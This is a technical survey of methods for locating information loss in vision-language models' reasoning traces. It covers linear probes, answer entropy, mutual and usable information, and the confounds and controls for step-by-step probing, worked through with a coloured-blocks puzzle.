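# Locating Information Loss in the Step-by-Step Reasoning of Vision-Language Models with Linear Probes and Answer Entropy

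## How a vision-language model reasons in steps, and what can be measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer a question about an image. This text may be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, so researchers also measure the model directly. Two of their tools are the linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal states, and answer entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible answers. Researchers can apply either tool after each step of the reasoning and plot the results as a curve. They hope that a bend in the curve marks the place where the reasoning went wrong.

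Suppose an image shows five blocks in a row: red, green, blue, yellow and blue, from left to right. The question is how many blocks have the colour of the block just right of the green one, and the options are A (one), B (two), C (three) and D (four). Answering takes three steps. The model has to read the row, then find the block next to the green one and identify its colour, then count the blocks of that colour. It might write the following, with a blank line between the second sentence and the third:

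> 1. The blocks from left to right are red, green, blue, yellow, and blue.
> 2. The block to the right of the green one is blue.
> 3. Two blocks are blue, so the answer is B.

Now suppose the third sentence were "One block is blue, so the answer is A". The first sentence would still describe the image correctly, but the answer would be wrong. Longer reasoning sometimes turns a correct reading of an image into a wrong answer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* that stopping the model earlier corrected some of its wrong answers. These errors are puzzling because the image stays available to the model throughout its reasoning.

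### From the image to the trace

The image enters the language model as a sequence of image tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for one example, Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google DeepMind. Its image encoder, a separate network, divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid of patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. As *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256, and a linear projection converts each one to the width the language model uses. Each image token therefore corresponds to a 56-by-56-pixel square, though it can also carry information from outside that square because the encoder mixes information across patches.

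Other models turn images into tokens differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two group of encoder vectors into one image token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 4 offers several limits on the number of image tokens, from 70 to 1,120. Its 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder and projects raw pixel patches straight into the language model, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

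The image tokens and the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) form one sequence, which passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma-3-4B. After each layer, the model has one vector, called the hidden state, for every position in the sequence. Each hidden state in Gemma-3-4B consists of 2,560 numbers. The 256 image tokens alone have 8,704 hidden states (256 × 34), none of which is labelled with the information it encodes. To find the colour of the third block inside the model, a researcher has to choose a position and a layer.

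Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state (Gao, Fan and colleagues, *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference*, 2026). It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. When the trace has reached "The block right of the green one is", the query at the last word might match the keys at the image positions around the third block, whose values would add information about its colour. It might equally match the key at the word "blue" in the first sentence. A causal mask, part of the standard design described in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), prevents any position from attending to later ones. Gemma 3 relaxes the mask within an image, so that image tokens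 can attend to one another in both directions.

To produce a word, the model converts the last layer's hidden state at the final position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary (about 262,000 in Gemma 4). It selects one entry, appends it to the sequence, and repeats this for the new position. A trace is the reasoning text that a model generates in one attempt at a question.

The model processes the image positions only once. Gao and colleagues divide the process into three stages: encoding the image; prefilling, in which the language model processes the image and the question in a single pass; and decoding, in which it generates one token at a time. During prefilling, every layer derives keys and values from the hidden states at every position and stores them. During decoding, the model reads these stored states for each new token, so it need not compute the earlier positions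 again.

In a model of this standard kind, the stored states at the image positions are exactly the same when the trace reaches its third sentence as they were before its first. If the colour of the fifth block has dropped out of the reasoning by then, the loss must come from what the later positions read from those states or from how they used it. Because of the causal mask, the image states also do not depend on the question when the image comes first, so they would be the same if the question were about the table under the blocks. Text that precedes the image does alter them, as Gao and colleagues point out.

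What later positions take from the image varies. *KVCapsule* (2026), which presents a method for compressing the store, compares the image tokens that received most attention at different moments of generation. The overlap between the first decoding step and the fifth or tenth was only 0.16. A decoding step is a single generated token, much smaller than a step of reasoning. But attention weights are weak evidence about content. Gao and colleagues show a document page on which several almost empty patches in the top margin received high attention. If attention shifted away from the blue blocks, that alone would not show that the model had stopped using their colour.

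In several newer designs, some layers do not let a new token consult the whole store. In most sizes of Gemma 4, five out of six layers use a sliding window, in which a token attends only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. Once the trace has outgrown the window, only the remaining layers can attend to the image directly. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that the Qwen3.5 models have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary, which it updates at every token, instead of an entry for each position (*Beyond K/V Caches*, 2026). In such a layer, the image's contribution could fade as the trace grows.

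*Just MLPs* (2026) provides partial evidence of how much that matters in practice for Qwen3.5-4B. Removing the image's contribution from the summaries in all 24 linear-attention layers had only a limited effect on benchmark scores, but blocking text positions from reading the stored image in two of the eight full-attention layers lowered scores substantially on two benchmarks. This model therefore seems to get most of the image information it needs from the position-by-position store. However, the evidence consists of final scores on image questions and does not track the model along a reasoning trace.

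Image features can also enter the language model at more than one point. Qwen3-VL supplies them at the input and adds further encoder features to the hidden states of its first three layers, a design known as DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry the answers follow. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, supplied the recoloured version either at the input alone or at the later entries alone, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, changing the input altered 65 to 74% of the answers, and changing the later entries altered none. In the original DeepStack model, changing the input altered only 5% of the answers, and changing the later entries altered 63%. The models answered directly, without a reasoning trace, but the results suggest that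 colour can enter at different depths in models that share a design.

### Where one step ends

A reasoning step is one segment of a trace, and researchers have to decide where each segment ends. The prefix for a step is the model's full input at that point: the image, the question, and the trace up to the end of the step. Researchers take their measurements at the end of a prefix, so their choice of boundaries determines what they measure.

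In the blocks trace, cutting at the numbers gives three steps. Cutting at blank lines gives two, because no blank line separates the first two sentences, so nothing is measured between reading the row and finding the block. A third method cuts after equal numbers of tokens. Suppose each word counts as one token, numerals and punctuation are ignored, and a cut falls after every eight words. The first piece then ends at "yellow", before the trace has mentioned the second blue block. The second ends at "the green one", just before the trace names the colour. The third ends at "so the", which leaves the answer in a remainder of three words. A probe for the colour of the block next to the green one would thus receive a state from just before the word "blue" under this method and from just after it with cuts at the numbers, and the two readings would mean rather different things.

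Most researchers split reasoning into steps at blank lines. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that this can put a boundary in the middle of a derivation or a piece of code, and that it works poorly for a model that prefers single line breaks. It therefore counts a blank line only where it follows the end of a sentence. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) justifies using blank lines by citing a large data set in which human annotators worked with newline-separated steps that often matched intuitive subgoals, but it acknowledges that direct validation is limited. *TRACES* (2026), a method for stopping text-only models early, also uses line breaks and acknowledges that this is a heuristic.

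*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) provides the most useful numbers, again for text-only models. It classified segments by the kind of mental process they expressed and found that 82.2% of the segments between blank lines contained exactly one kind. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead raised this share from 73.2% to 89.0% and the average number of segments per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. Step 50 would therefore fall about 45% of the way through an average trace split at blank lines, but about 27% of the way through one split by sentence.

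Traces also differ in length, so their curves are awkward to average. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring segments until a trace has at most 100, so a trace of 140 segments becomes 60 single segments and 40 pairs. *CoLT* (2026), which trains multimodal models to reason in hidden states without writing text, lets each hidden step stand for an equal share of the tokens in a written explanation. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), who use "reasoning step" for the whole prefix, rescale every trace to run from 0 to 1. The curves are then equally long, but the same position can correspond to different stages of reasoning. At the halfway mark, the model may already be counting blue blocks in one trace and still be listing colours in another.

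### Two measurements and the access they need

A linear probe tests what a simple classifier can read from a hidden state. For the blocks, a researcher would collect many such images, run the model on each, and save the hidden state at the end of the second step. The researcher would then train a linear classifier to predict the colour of the block next to the green one from that state alone, leaving the model unchanged. If the classifier does well on images outside its training set, the colour is decodable at that position and layer. Such probes are small. The one in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) has about 18,000 parameters and maps a state of 3,584 numbers to scores for five answer choices. It works on a single pass, before the model has generated any reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*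 (2026) applies the same idea to successive steps, but in text-only models. Both papers caution that a successful probe shows that the information can be read from the state, but not whether the model uses it.

Answer entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the model's own answer distribution is after each prefix. This distribution gives a probability for each of the options A to D. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If B has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about a quarter of a bit. It would be the same with 97% on A, so low entropy suggests that the model has committed to an answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues obtain such a distribution by placing "Answer:" after a prefix, reading the probabilities of the option letters as the next token, and rescaling them to add up to one. They track the probability of the correct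 letter, but the entropy can be calculated from the same probabilities.

Probes require more access to a model than entropy does. A probe needs hidden states, which in practice an outside researcher can record only if the model has open weights, meaning that the developer has published its parameters. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 both have open weights, and both come with a mode or variant that writes out a trace. To measure entropy, a researcher needs only the output probabilities for the answer options and a way to cut the trace at a chosen point and have the model answer from there.

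If a provider does not disclose probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by having the model answer from the same prefix many times and counting the answers. This is slower and less precise than reading the probabilities directly. An option with a probability of 5% will be missing from a set of 20 samples more than a third of the time, which tends to make the estimated entropy too low. Sampling also doesn't work if the provider withholds the reasoning trace or does not let users continue from part of it.

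As a result, most of what these methods can show concerns open models, usually small ones. The 18 models that Sánchez Villegas and colleagues studied have between 2 and 38 billion parameters. Open models ranked well below the top closed model on June 19, 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare the text answers of two models without knowing which is which. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, was first, the best open model was fifteenth, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was forty-third, according to the ranking reproduced in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Measurements on open models cannot establish whether a curve found in an 8-billion-parameter model would look the same in a model of Claude Fable 5's class.

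## What it means for information to be lost

A probe that can identify a block's colour after the first step of a trace may fail after the third. The model usually still has the colour information, because a standard model keeps everything it has computed about the image until it finishes answering. "Loss" therefore needs a more careful definition than its literal meaning.

### Mutual information and the stored context

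Let Y be the fact of interest, here the colour of the block just right of the green one, and let S be a state of the model, such as the hidden state at the end of a step. Suppose a researcher generates many images in which that block is equally often red, blue, yellow or white. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the colour before anyone consults the state. With four equally likely colours, it is 2 bits. H(Y|S) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state. Mutual information is the difference:

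I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

The state carries 2 bits of information about the colour if it always determines the colour, and 0 bits if it leaves all four colours equally likely. This quantity is a property of the whole collection of images, because the colour in any single image is fixed and there is no uncertainty to reduce.

Now let C be everything the model has stored by the end of one step: the states at the image positions, the question and the trace so far. The next step adds some new states, N, and deletes nothing. By the chain rule for mutual information,

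I(Y;C,N) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;N|C)

The last term cannot be negative, so the total cannot fall. It also cannot rise, because the model computes the new states from the stored ones and the random draws that select each word, and those draws are independent of the block. Given C, the new states add no information about the colour, so the last term is zero. The information in the whole context therefore stays constant throughout the trace, and anything the image encoder failed to capture stays missing.

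This argument assumes that the model keeps all its states and receives no further input. Compressing the stored states can discard information, and a tool that returns an enlarged crop of the image can add some. When both assumptions hold, "loss" has to mean loss at a given position or loss to a given reader, where a reader is any procedure that predicts the fact from a state, such as a probe or a later layer.

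Information loss is hard to establish even at one position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in text-only transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. For any two prompts, the parameter settings that give them the same state form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation avoids this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the parameters into it. They also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts with the same state. If every prompt has its own last-token state, that state determines the entire prompt, including a colour mentioned a thousand words earlier.

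The theorem concerns text and idealised real-valued parameters, and Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization (rounding numbers to a coarse set of values) as one way to break it. At finite precision, the theorem cannot hold for every possible image. One hidden state in Gemma-3-4B can hold 40,960 bits at 16 bits per number, whereas an uncompressed 896-by-896 colour image takes up about 19 million bits, which means that many images must share a state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related point that language models are invertible only for suitably restricted inputs, not arbitrary ones. A state can still easily hold 2 bits about one block even if it cannot identify the whole image.

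A state can determine a colour that no available method can extract. The recovery algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the text-only model GPT-2, also treats efficient computation as the hard part.

### What a probe's score can show

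Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that takes the reader into account. Choose a class V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. Each predictor gives a probability to every colour, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true one. Let H_V(Y|S) be the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the class can reach using the state, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without the state. Usable information is then

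I_V(S→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|S)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, it also depends on what the predictors can do.

By the data processing inequality, processing S cannot increase its mutual information with Y, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message increases its usable information. Usable information can therefore rise and fall along a trace even when mutual information does not change.

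A trained probe gives a lower bound on mutual information. Its cross-entropy equals H(Y|S) plus a penalty for every departure of its probabilities from the correct ones, and the penalty is never negative. Hence

I(Y;S) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

For the four colours, suppose the probe's cross-entropy on new images is 0.5 bits, as it would be if the probe always gave the true colour a probability of about 71%. The state then contains at least 1.5 bits about the colour. If the cross-entropy is 1.6 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%, the state contains at least 0.4 bits. This is only a lower bound, so the state may still hold all 2 bits. An overconfident probe can have a cross-entropy above 2 bits, which makes the bound negative and uninformative.

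If these two scores came from successive steps, the lower bound would have fallen by 1.1 bits, but both states could still contain the full 2 bits. If the researcher trained both probes equally well, the drop is evidence that the colour has become harder to read linearly. The scores are also estimates from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues prove that for sufficiently simple classes of predictor, the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

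### Five ways for a colour to go missing

In the faulty version of the blocks trace, the model lists all five colours correctly and then counts only one blue block. Suppose a linear probe for the colour of the fifth block fails on the hidden state at the end of the second sentence. The probe could fail for at least five reasons.

| Situation | What happened to the fifth block's colour | Evidence for it |
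|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | The image tokens do not distinguish a blue fifth block from a white one. | Changing the block's colour barely changes the image tokens, and strong probes fail on them. |
| Erased from the current state | The state at the end of the first sentence contained the colour, but the newly computed state does not. | A probe succeeds on the earlier state, and strong probes fail on the current one. |
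| Moved to another position | The state at some other word in the trace contains it. | A probe succeeds at that word. |
| Restated in the text | The first sentence gives it in words. | Someone who sees the trace without the image can name the colour. |
| Present in a nonlinear form | The current state determines it, but a linear classifier cannot read it. | A small neural network succeeds on the same state. |

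"Erased" is a slightly misleading word, since the earlier state stays in the store. The situations can also overlap. In the faulty trace, the first sentence ends with "and blue", which restates the colour regardless of what the hidden states contain. A text-only model could count the blue blocks from that sentence, so the miscount need not involve any loss of visual information.

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. One successful probe is enough to show that the colour is at another position or present in nonlinear form. It is harder to show that the colour is absent, because a stronger probe might find it where all the others failed.

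A linear classifier can completely miss a fact that the state determines. Suppose the third and fifth blocks are each blue or white at random, and the state contains one number for each block, +1 for blue and −1 for white. The classifier must predict whether the two blocks match. They match exactly when the product of the numbers is +1, but a linear classifier can only weight the numbers and add them. Its best prediction is 50% for each answer, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the usable information is zero. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the two numbers determine the answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information and low usable information.

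### Does a description limit the answer?

The data processing inequality also lies behind a claim about models that describe an image before reasoning about it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. They argue that the description is a bottleneck. Writing A for the answer, D for the description, X for the image and q for the question, they claim that

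I(A;X|q) ≤ I(D;X|q)

They offer this only "by analogy" to the data processing inequality, and the analogy does not hold. The inequality requires the answer to depend on the image only through the description, which would be true if the model lost access to the image after describing it. But in MIRL, the model generates its reasoning and answer from the image, the question and the description together.

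Suppose the description is "A row of coloured blocks" for every image. It contains no information about which image the model received, but the model can still attend to the image tokens, count the blue blocks and answer correctly. The bound that does hold has an extra term:

I(A;X|q) ≤ I(D;X|q) + I(A;X|D,q)

The extra term is the information the answer takes from the image beyond what the description provides. A researcher would want to measure this term to find out whether a model goes back to the image while reasoning, but the bottleneck claim leaves it out.

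Zhang and colleagues have evidence that descriptions matter. They scored each description by how strongly its words depended on the image, and tested the model on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista after removing questions it could answer without the image. Accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest-scoring group to 80% in the highest, so the score predicts success well. The 32% does not refute the bound, because some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses and a low-scoring description can still contain the needed fact. But it gives little support to the idea that a poor description prevents a correct answer.

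The score is only a rough proxy for mutual information. Zhang and colleagues take the model's log-probability for each word of the description with the image, subtract its log-probability without the image, and average the differences. A model that misreads a blue block as purple could score highly, because seeing the image made "purple" more likely. The score still helps in training, where continuing from the highest-scoring descriptions gave an average accuracy of 70.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 68.7% for descriptions chosen at random.

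### Translation that looks like loss

Visual information can also seem to disappear when it moves from the image positions to the question. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, examined two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, on six kinds of question about photographs. Their curves run over the models' 32 layers, not over reasoning steps. At each layer they averaged the hidden states at the image positions into one vector and those at the question positions into another. They then divided the information that the two vectors provide about the model's score for the correct answer into four parts:

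- redundant information, which either vector provides;
- vision-unique information, which only the image vector provides;
- language-unique information, which only the question vector provides;
- synergy, which requires both vectors together.

Vision-unique information peaked in the first layers and then declined, while language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, language-unique information averaged about 82% of the total and vision-unique information about 6%. The question positions attend to the image, so the information they contain can come from it, and a decline in vision-unique information alone doesn't show that the model lost the visual information. Wu and colleagues interpret the pattern as translation, in which the model converts visual evidence into the states at the question positions and then uses those states.

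A colour copied to the question positions would be redundant rather than language-unique as long as the image vector also provided it. Averaging may explain part of the difference. An average over hundreds of image tokens might show that there is blue somewhere in the picture without showing which block is blue, so it could lose a block's colour that the separate image states still contain.

Wu and colleagues warn against taking the absolute bit values literally and put more trust in the overall pattern. With the formula in their appendix, at least one of the vision-unique and language-unique parts would be zero in every task. But they report positive values for both in five of the six tasks for LLaVA-1.5, so the figures cannot come from that formula alone.

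One of Wu and colleagues' own tests also fits the translation account poorly. When they blocked the question positions in LLaVA-1.6 from attending to the image, language-unique information rose by about 4 to 10% in three of the six tasks. It should have fallen if those positions had been getting visual information through attention. They call the increase compensation, but it is unclear where the compensating visual information would have come from. Translation is still a plausible explanation of the curves.

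### When a decoder fails to redraw the image

Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, concluded much more strongly from a decoder's failure that a language model had irreversibly transformed the visual information it received and that its hidden states contained approximately none that could be recovered. They converted each 256-by-256-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a fixed codebook and fed the codes to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 images of facial skin with written analyses. They then trained one decoder to redraw the image from the vectors that entered the language model, and another of the same design to redraw it from the hidden states at the same positions. The first decoder produced clear faces and the second produced noise.

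The comparison is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that the decoder could never have worked. But it tests only one decoder design, and a decoder's failure doesn't set an upper limit on the information in the hidden states, just as a probe's cross-entropy of 1.6 bits doesn't. Yu and colleagues concede that a small amount of visual signal may survive, since a training loss for recovering the image vectors from the hidden states went down.

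The theorem about text prompts is another reason for doubt, because the image enters the language model here as a sequence of discrete codes, much as words do. If the theorem carries over to this fine-tuned model, the hidden states at the 1,024 positions together determine the codes, and the codes are enough to draw a clear face. Rounding in the model's 16-bit arithmetic could break that guarantee. Still, the noise is compatible with hidden states that contain the whole face in a form this decoder did not learn to decode. Other decoders are possible. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) pairs a convolutional decoder with a module built to invert the particular model's vision components, and applies it to hidden states about two-thirds of the way up two vision-language models.

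Yu and colleagues also say the model understood the images even though it did not remember them. Their evidence for understanding is weak, because they judged the written analyses by length, structure and terminology. Fine-tuning on 50 images instead of 1,000 barely changed the average length, from 4,221 characters to 4,178, which they attribute to what the language model already knew about dermatology. A model with that knowledge could write a long, well-organised skin analysis without using the image, so it may never have learned to extract the visual features it supposedly forgot.

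## Linear probes trained at successive reasoning steps

When researchers train a probe at the end of each reasoning step and plot the scores, a bend in the curve may reflect a change inside the model. It may also reflect the choice of label, how the probes are trained, or the mix of problems that reach each step.

### From traces to a curve

The researcher first chooses a label, such as the colour of the fifth block, and has the model generate traces for many images whose blocks vary in colour. The researcher then cuts each trace into steps and saves the hidden state at the last token of every step, after every layer. Each saved state becomes one example, paired with the true colour.

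The researcher then fits a separate classifier for each step and layer, usually a logistic regression. Let z be the hidden state after standardisation, which subtracts the training-set mean from each number in the state and divides by its standard deviation. For every colour k, the probe has a vector of weights w_k and a bias b_k, and it gives that colour the probability

p_k(z) = exp(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j)

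where the sum runs over all the colours. Training looks for the weights and biases that minimise

J = −(1/n) Σ_i log₂ p_{y_i}(z_i) + (α/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

where n is the number of training examples and y_i is the true colour in example i. The first term is the probe's cross-entropy in bits, the same quantity that bounds mutual information. The second term penalises large weights. If α is very large, the probe ignores the state and gives each colour its overall frequency. If α is close to zero, the probe can fit accidents of the training set. For Gemma-3-4B and four colours, one probe has 10,244 parameters, and a three-step trace calls for 102 probes, one for each combination of step and layer.

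In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed two text-only models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the two-class version of this loss. They tried eight values of α between 0.0001 and 1,000 and chose among them without using the questions on which they would score the probe. They split the data into fifths by question rather than by state, and scored each fifth with a probe trained on the other four.

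Splitting by problem matters because states from the same problem resemble one another. If one trace about an image were in the training set and another in the test set, the probe could predict the label from features specific to that image, without having learned anything general about colour.

Finally, the researcher plots accuracy on held-out problems against the reasoning step number, with one curve per layer. At 80% accuracy on 200 held-out images, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a dip of that size is weak evidence of information loss. A researcher who reports only the best layer should select it on separate problems, because the highest of 34 noisy scores tends to be too high.

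### Four labels for the same states

Probes can be trained on the same hidden states to predict different labels, and the resulting curves measure different things. In the blocks puzzle, the model may end with the correct answer, B, or miscount and end with A.

| Label | Value if the model answers B | Value if it answers A | What the probe tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fact: colour of the fifth block | Blue | Blue | Whether a linear classifier can read this part of the image from the state |
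| Intermediate result: colour to count | Blue | Blue | Whether it can read something the model has to work out on the way |
| Correct final answer | B | B | Whether it can read the right option, whatever the model goes on to write |
| Success of this trace | Yes | No | Whether it can tell that this attempt will end correctly |

A visual fact has the same value at every step because the image does not change. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) trains logistic-regression probes for the attributes of objects in images, using dataset annotations of whether an attribute is present as labels.

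The model has to work out an intermediate result, so the probe's curve for that result should normally rise at some step. Some intermediate facts also change during the reasoning. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), text-only models complete plans one action at a time. After each new action, a separate probe for each statement about the world predicts whether that statement is true. A high score requires the model's hidden states to reflect these changes.

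A probe's curve for the correct final answer often rises at the end simply because the model writes its answer there. The label can also be hard to learn if the options are in a different order for each problem. "B" might then mean two blocks in one problem and four in another, so the probe has to predict a letter that has no fixed link to the count.

The success label describes an attempt rather than an image, so two traces about the same image can have different labels. It therefore suits telling good attempts from bad ones, but not tracking what the model has retained from the image.

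### Shared and retrained probes

In an invented example with a longer version of the puzzle, a researcher trains a probe for the fifth block's colour on states from the end of step 1. The probe scores 90% on held-out images, where guessing would give 25%, but only 30% on states from the end of step 4. A new probe trained on the step 4 states scores 90%, so the colour is as easy to read linearly as it was before. The first probe's score fell because the encoding changed, not because the model lost the colour.

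For example, suppose the state consists of two numbers and the block is either blue or white. At step 1, the first number is +1 for blue and −1 for white, and the second is unrelated to colour. At step 4, the two numbers have swapped roles. A probe with weights (1, 0) is always right at step 1 but no better than guessing at step 4. Retraining it at step 4 gives weights close to (0, 1), and the probe is always right again.

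All the states can also shift together without changing the direction of the encoding. If the first number still carried the information but was 5 higher in every state at step 4, the old probe would classify every block as blue and score 50%. Subtracting the mean of the states at step 4 would restore its accuracy without retraining. Standardising the states separately at each step therefore lets a researcher tell a common shift from a change of direction.

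A probe retrained at each step tests whether the fact is linearly readable there, while a single probe shared across steps tests whether the fact stays readable in the same form. A researcher can test both by training a probe at every step and evaluating each one at every other step. Mehrafarin and Konstas made this kind of comparison across 25 text tasks instead of across steps. They labeled each hidden state from a reasoning trace by whether inserting it into a run that had to answer immediately made the model answer correctly. For Llama, probes reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on their own task and 0.66 on other tasks, where 0.5 is chance. The tasks therefore seem to share part of the encoding, but using only a shared probe would have made the information look much weaker than it was.

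Mehrafarin and Konstas found that comparing probes' weights directly is an unreliable way to tell whether an encoding has changed. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For Llama, the weight vectors in the least similar pair had a median cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the differences between the two classes' average states. A classifier can put weight on one number in a state merely to cancel noise in another, so its weights may change even when the encoding does not. Differences between class averages, or the scores in a step-by-step grid, are better evidence of a change in encoding.

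Retraining a probe at a fixed layer can still miss a fact that has moved to another layer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of how vision-language models name several things in an image one after another, notes that what an earlier token computes at one layer is available to later tokens only from the next layer up. A fact passed between steps only through hidden states must therefore move up at least one layer each time, until no layers remain. The model can avoid this limit by rereading the fact from the hidden states at the image positions or by stating it in the generated text. If the colour is readable at layer 10 after step 1 but only at layer 14 after step 4, a researcher who probes only layer 10 will mistake the move for a loss.

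### What can fake a fall or a rise

The number of training examples often shrinks from step to step, because fewer traces reach step 8 than step 2. This matters a great deal because hidden states are so large. With 2,560 numbers per state, a linear classifier can usually separate up to 2,561 training examples into two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training accuracy is then uninformative, and accuracy on new problems suffers too. A probe at step 8 may therefore do worse than one at step 2 merely because it had less data. Training every probe on the same number of problems controls for this difference. Retraining the step-2 probe on progressively smaller samples also shows how much of a drop in accuracy the sample size could explain.

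The problems that remain at late steps also differ from those at early steps. Suppose 600 of 1,000 problems are easy and their traces end at step 3, while the other 400 are hard and their traces continue past it. If the probe is right on 95% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones at every step, its overall accuracy falls from 85% at step 3 to 70% at step 4, although nothing has changed within any trace. A researcher can avoid this by plotting only the problems whose traces reach the last step shown, or by drawing separate curves for traces of different lengths.

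Rescaling all traces to the same length keeps every problem in the curve but mixes different stages of the reasoning at each point. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 101 evenly spaced positions from each answer generated by text-only models, but used them to compare attention and activation patterns, not to train probes.

Hidden states also contain some information about how far a trace has progressed. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes on text-only models identified the correct one of ten progress intervals about 29% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If short traces are more often correct, a probe trained to predict success could score well by detecting that a trace is almost finished.

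The danger is greater when one probe covers all positions, as in the work of Mehrafarin and Konstas. To check for it, they shuffled the true labels among the states at each position, which preserved each position's share of positive labels but removed the link between labels and individual questions. For Llama, probes trained on the shuffled labels reached an AUROC of only 0.55, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on the real labels.

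Class imbalance can make a useless probe look accurate. In the same study, an average of 17% of Llama's states had the positive label, so a probe that always predicted the negative label would have been about 83% accurate. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore balanced the training data and reported AUROC, on which such a probe scores no better than chance.

Changes in label balance across steps can also make probe accuracy rise or fall. If 80% of the traces that reach step 2 eventually succeed but only 60% of those that reach step 6 do, the accuracy of a probe that always predicts success drops by 20 points between those steps. Plotting the accuracy of always predicting the most common label next to the probe's accuracy at each step would reveal this effect. Wang and colleagues used such a baseline when they probed for the correct option before generation.

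The most serious problem for visual questions is that the trace may already state the fact, as the blocks trace does in its first sentence, so a probe may only be detecting what the model has already written. One control is a text-only baseline that predicts the colour either from the words of the trace or from the model's hidden states when it processes the question and trace without the image. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the state contains image information beyond what the text provides.

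A second control keeps the same trace, including the sentence that describes the fifth block as blue, but replaces the image with one in which that block is white. The researcher runs the model on this pair to get new hidden states. If the probe predicts blue, it is relying on the text, and if it predicts white, it is relying on the image. The probe's training data contained no such conflicts, so a mixed result would be hard to interpret.

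*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the text to dominate. It swaps the image partway through a model's reasoning and measures accuracy, without using linear probes. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B was 88.8% accurate when it kept none of its earlier reasoning and 34.1% accurate when it kept all of it.

### Random labels as a control

A probe may also learn a task on its own from whatever it can identify in the states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using ELMo, an older text-only model. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each English word and, as a control task, to predict randomly assigned tags. Each word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags and kept it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

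The linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that it extracted more grammatical information.

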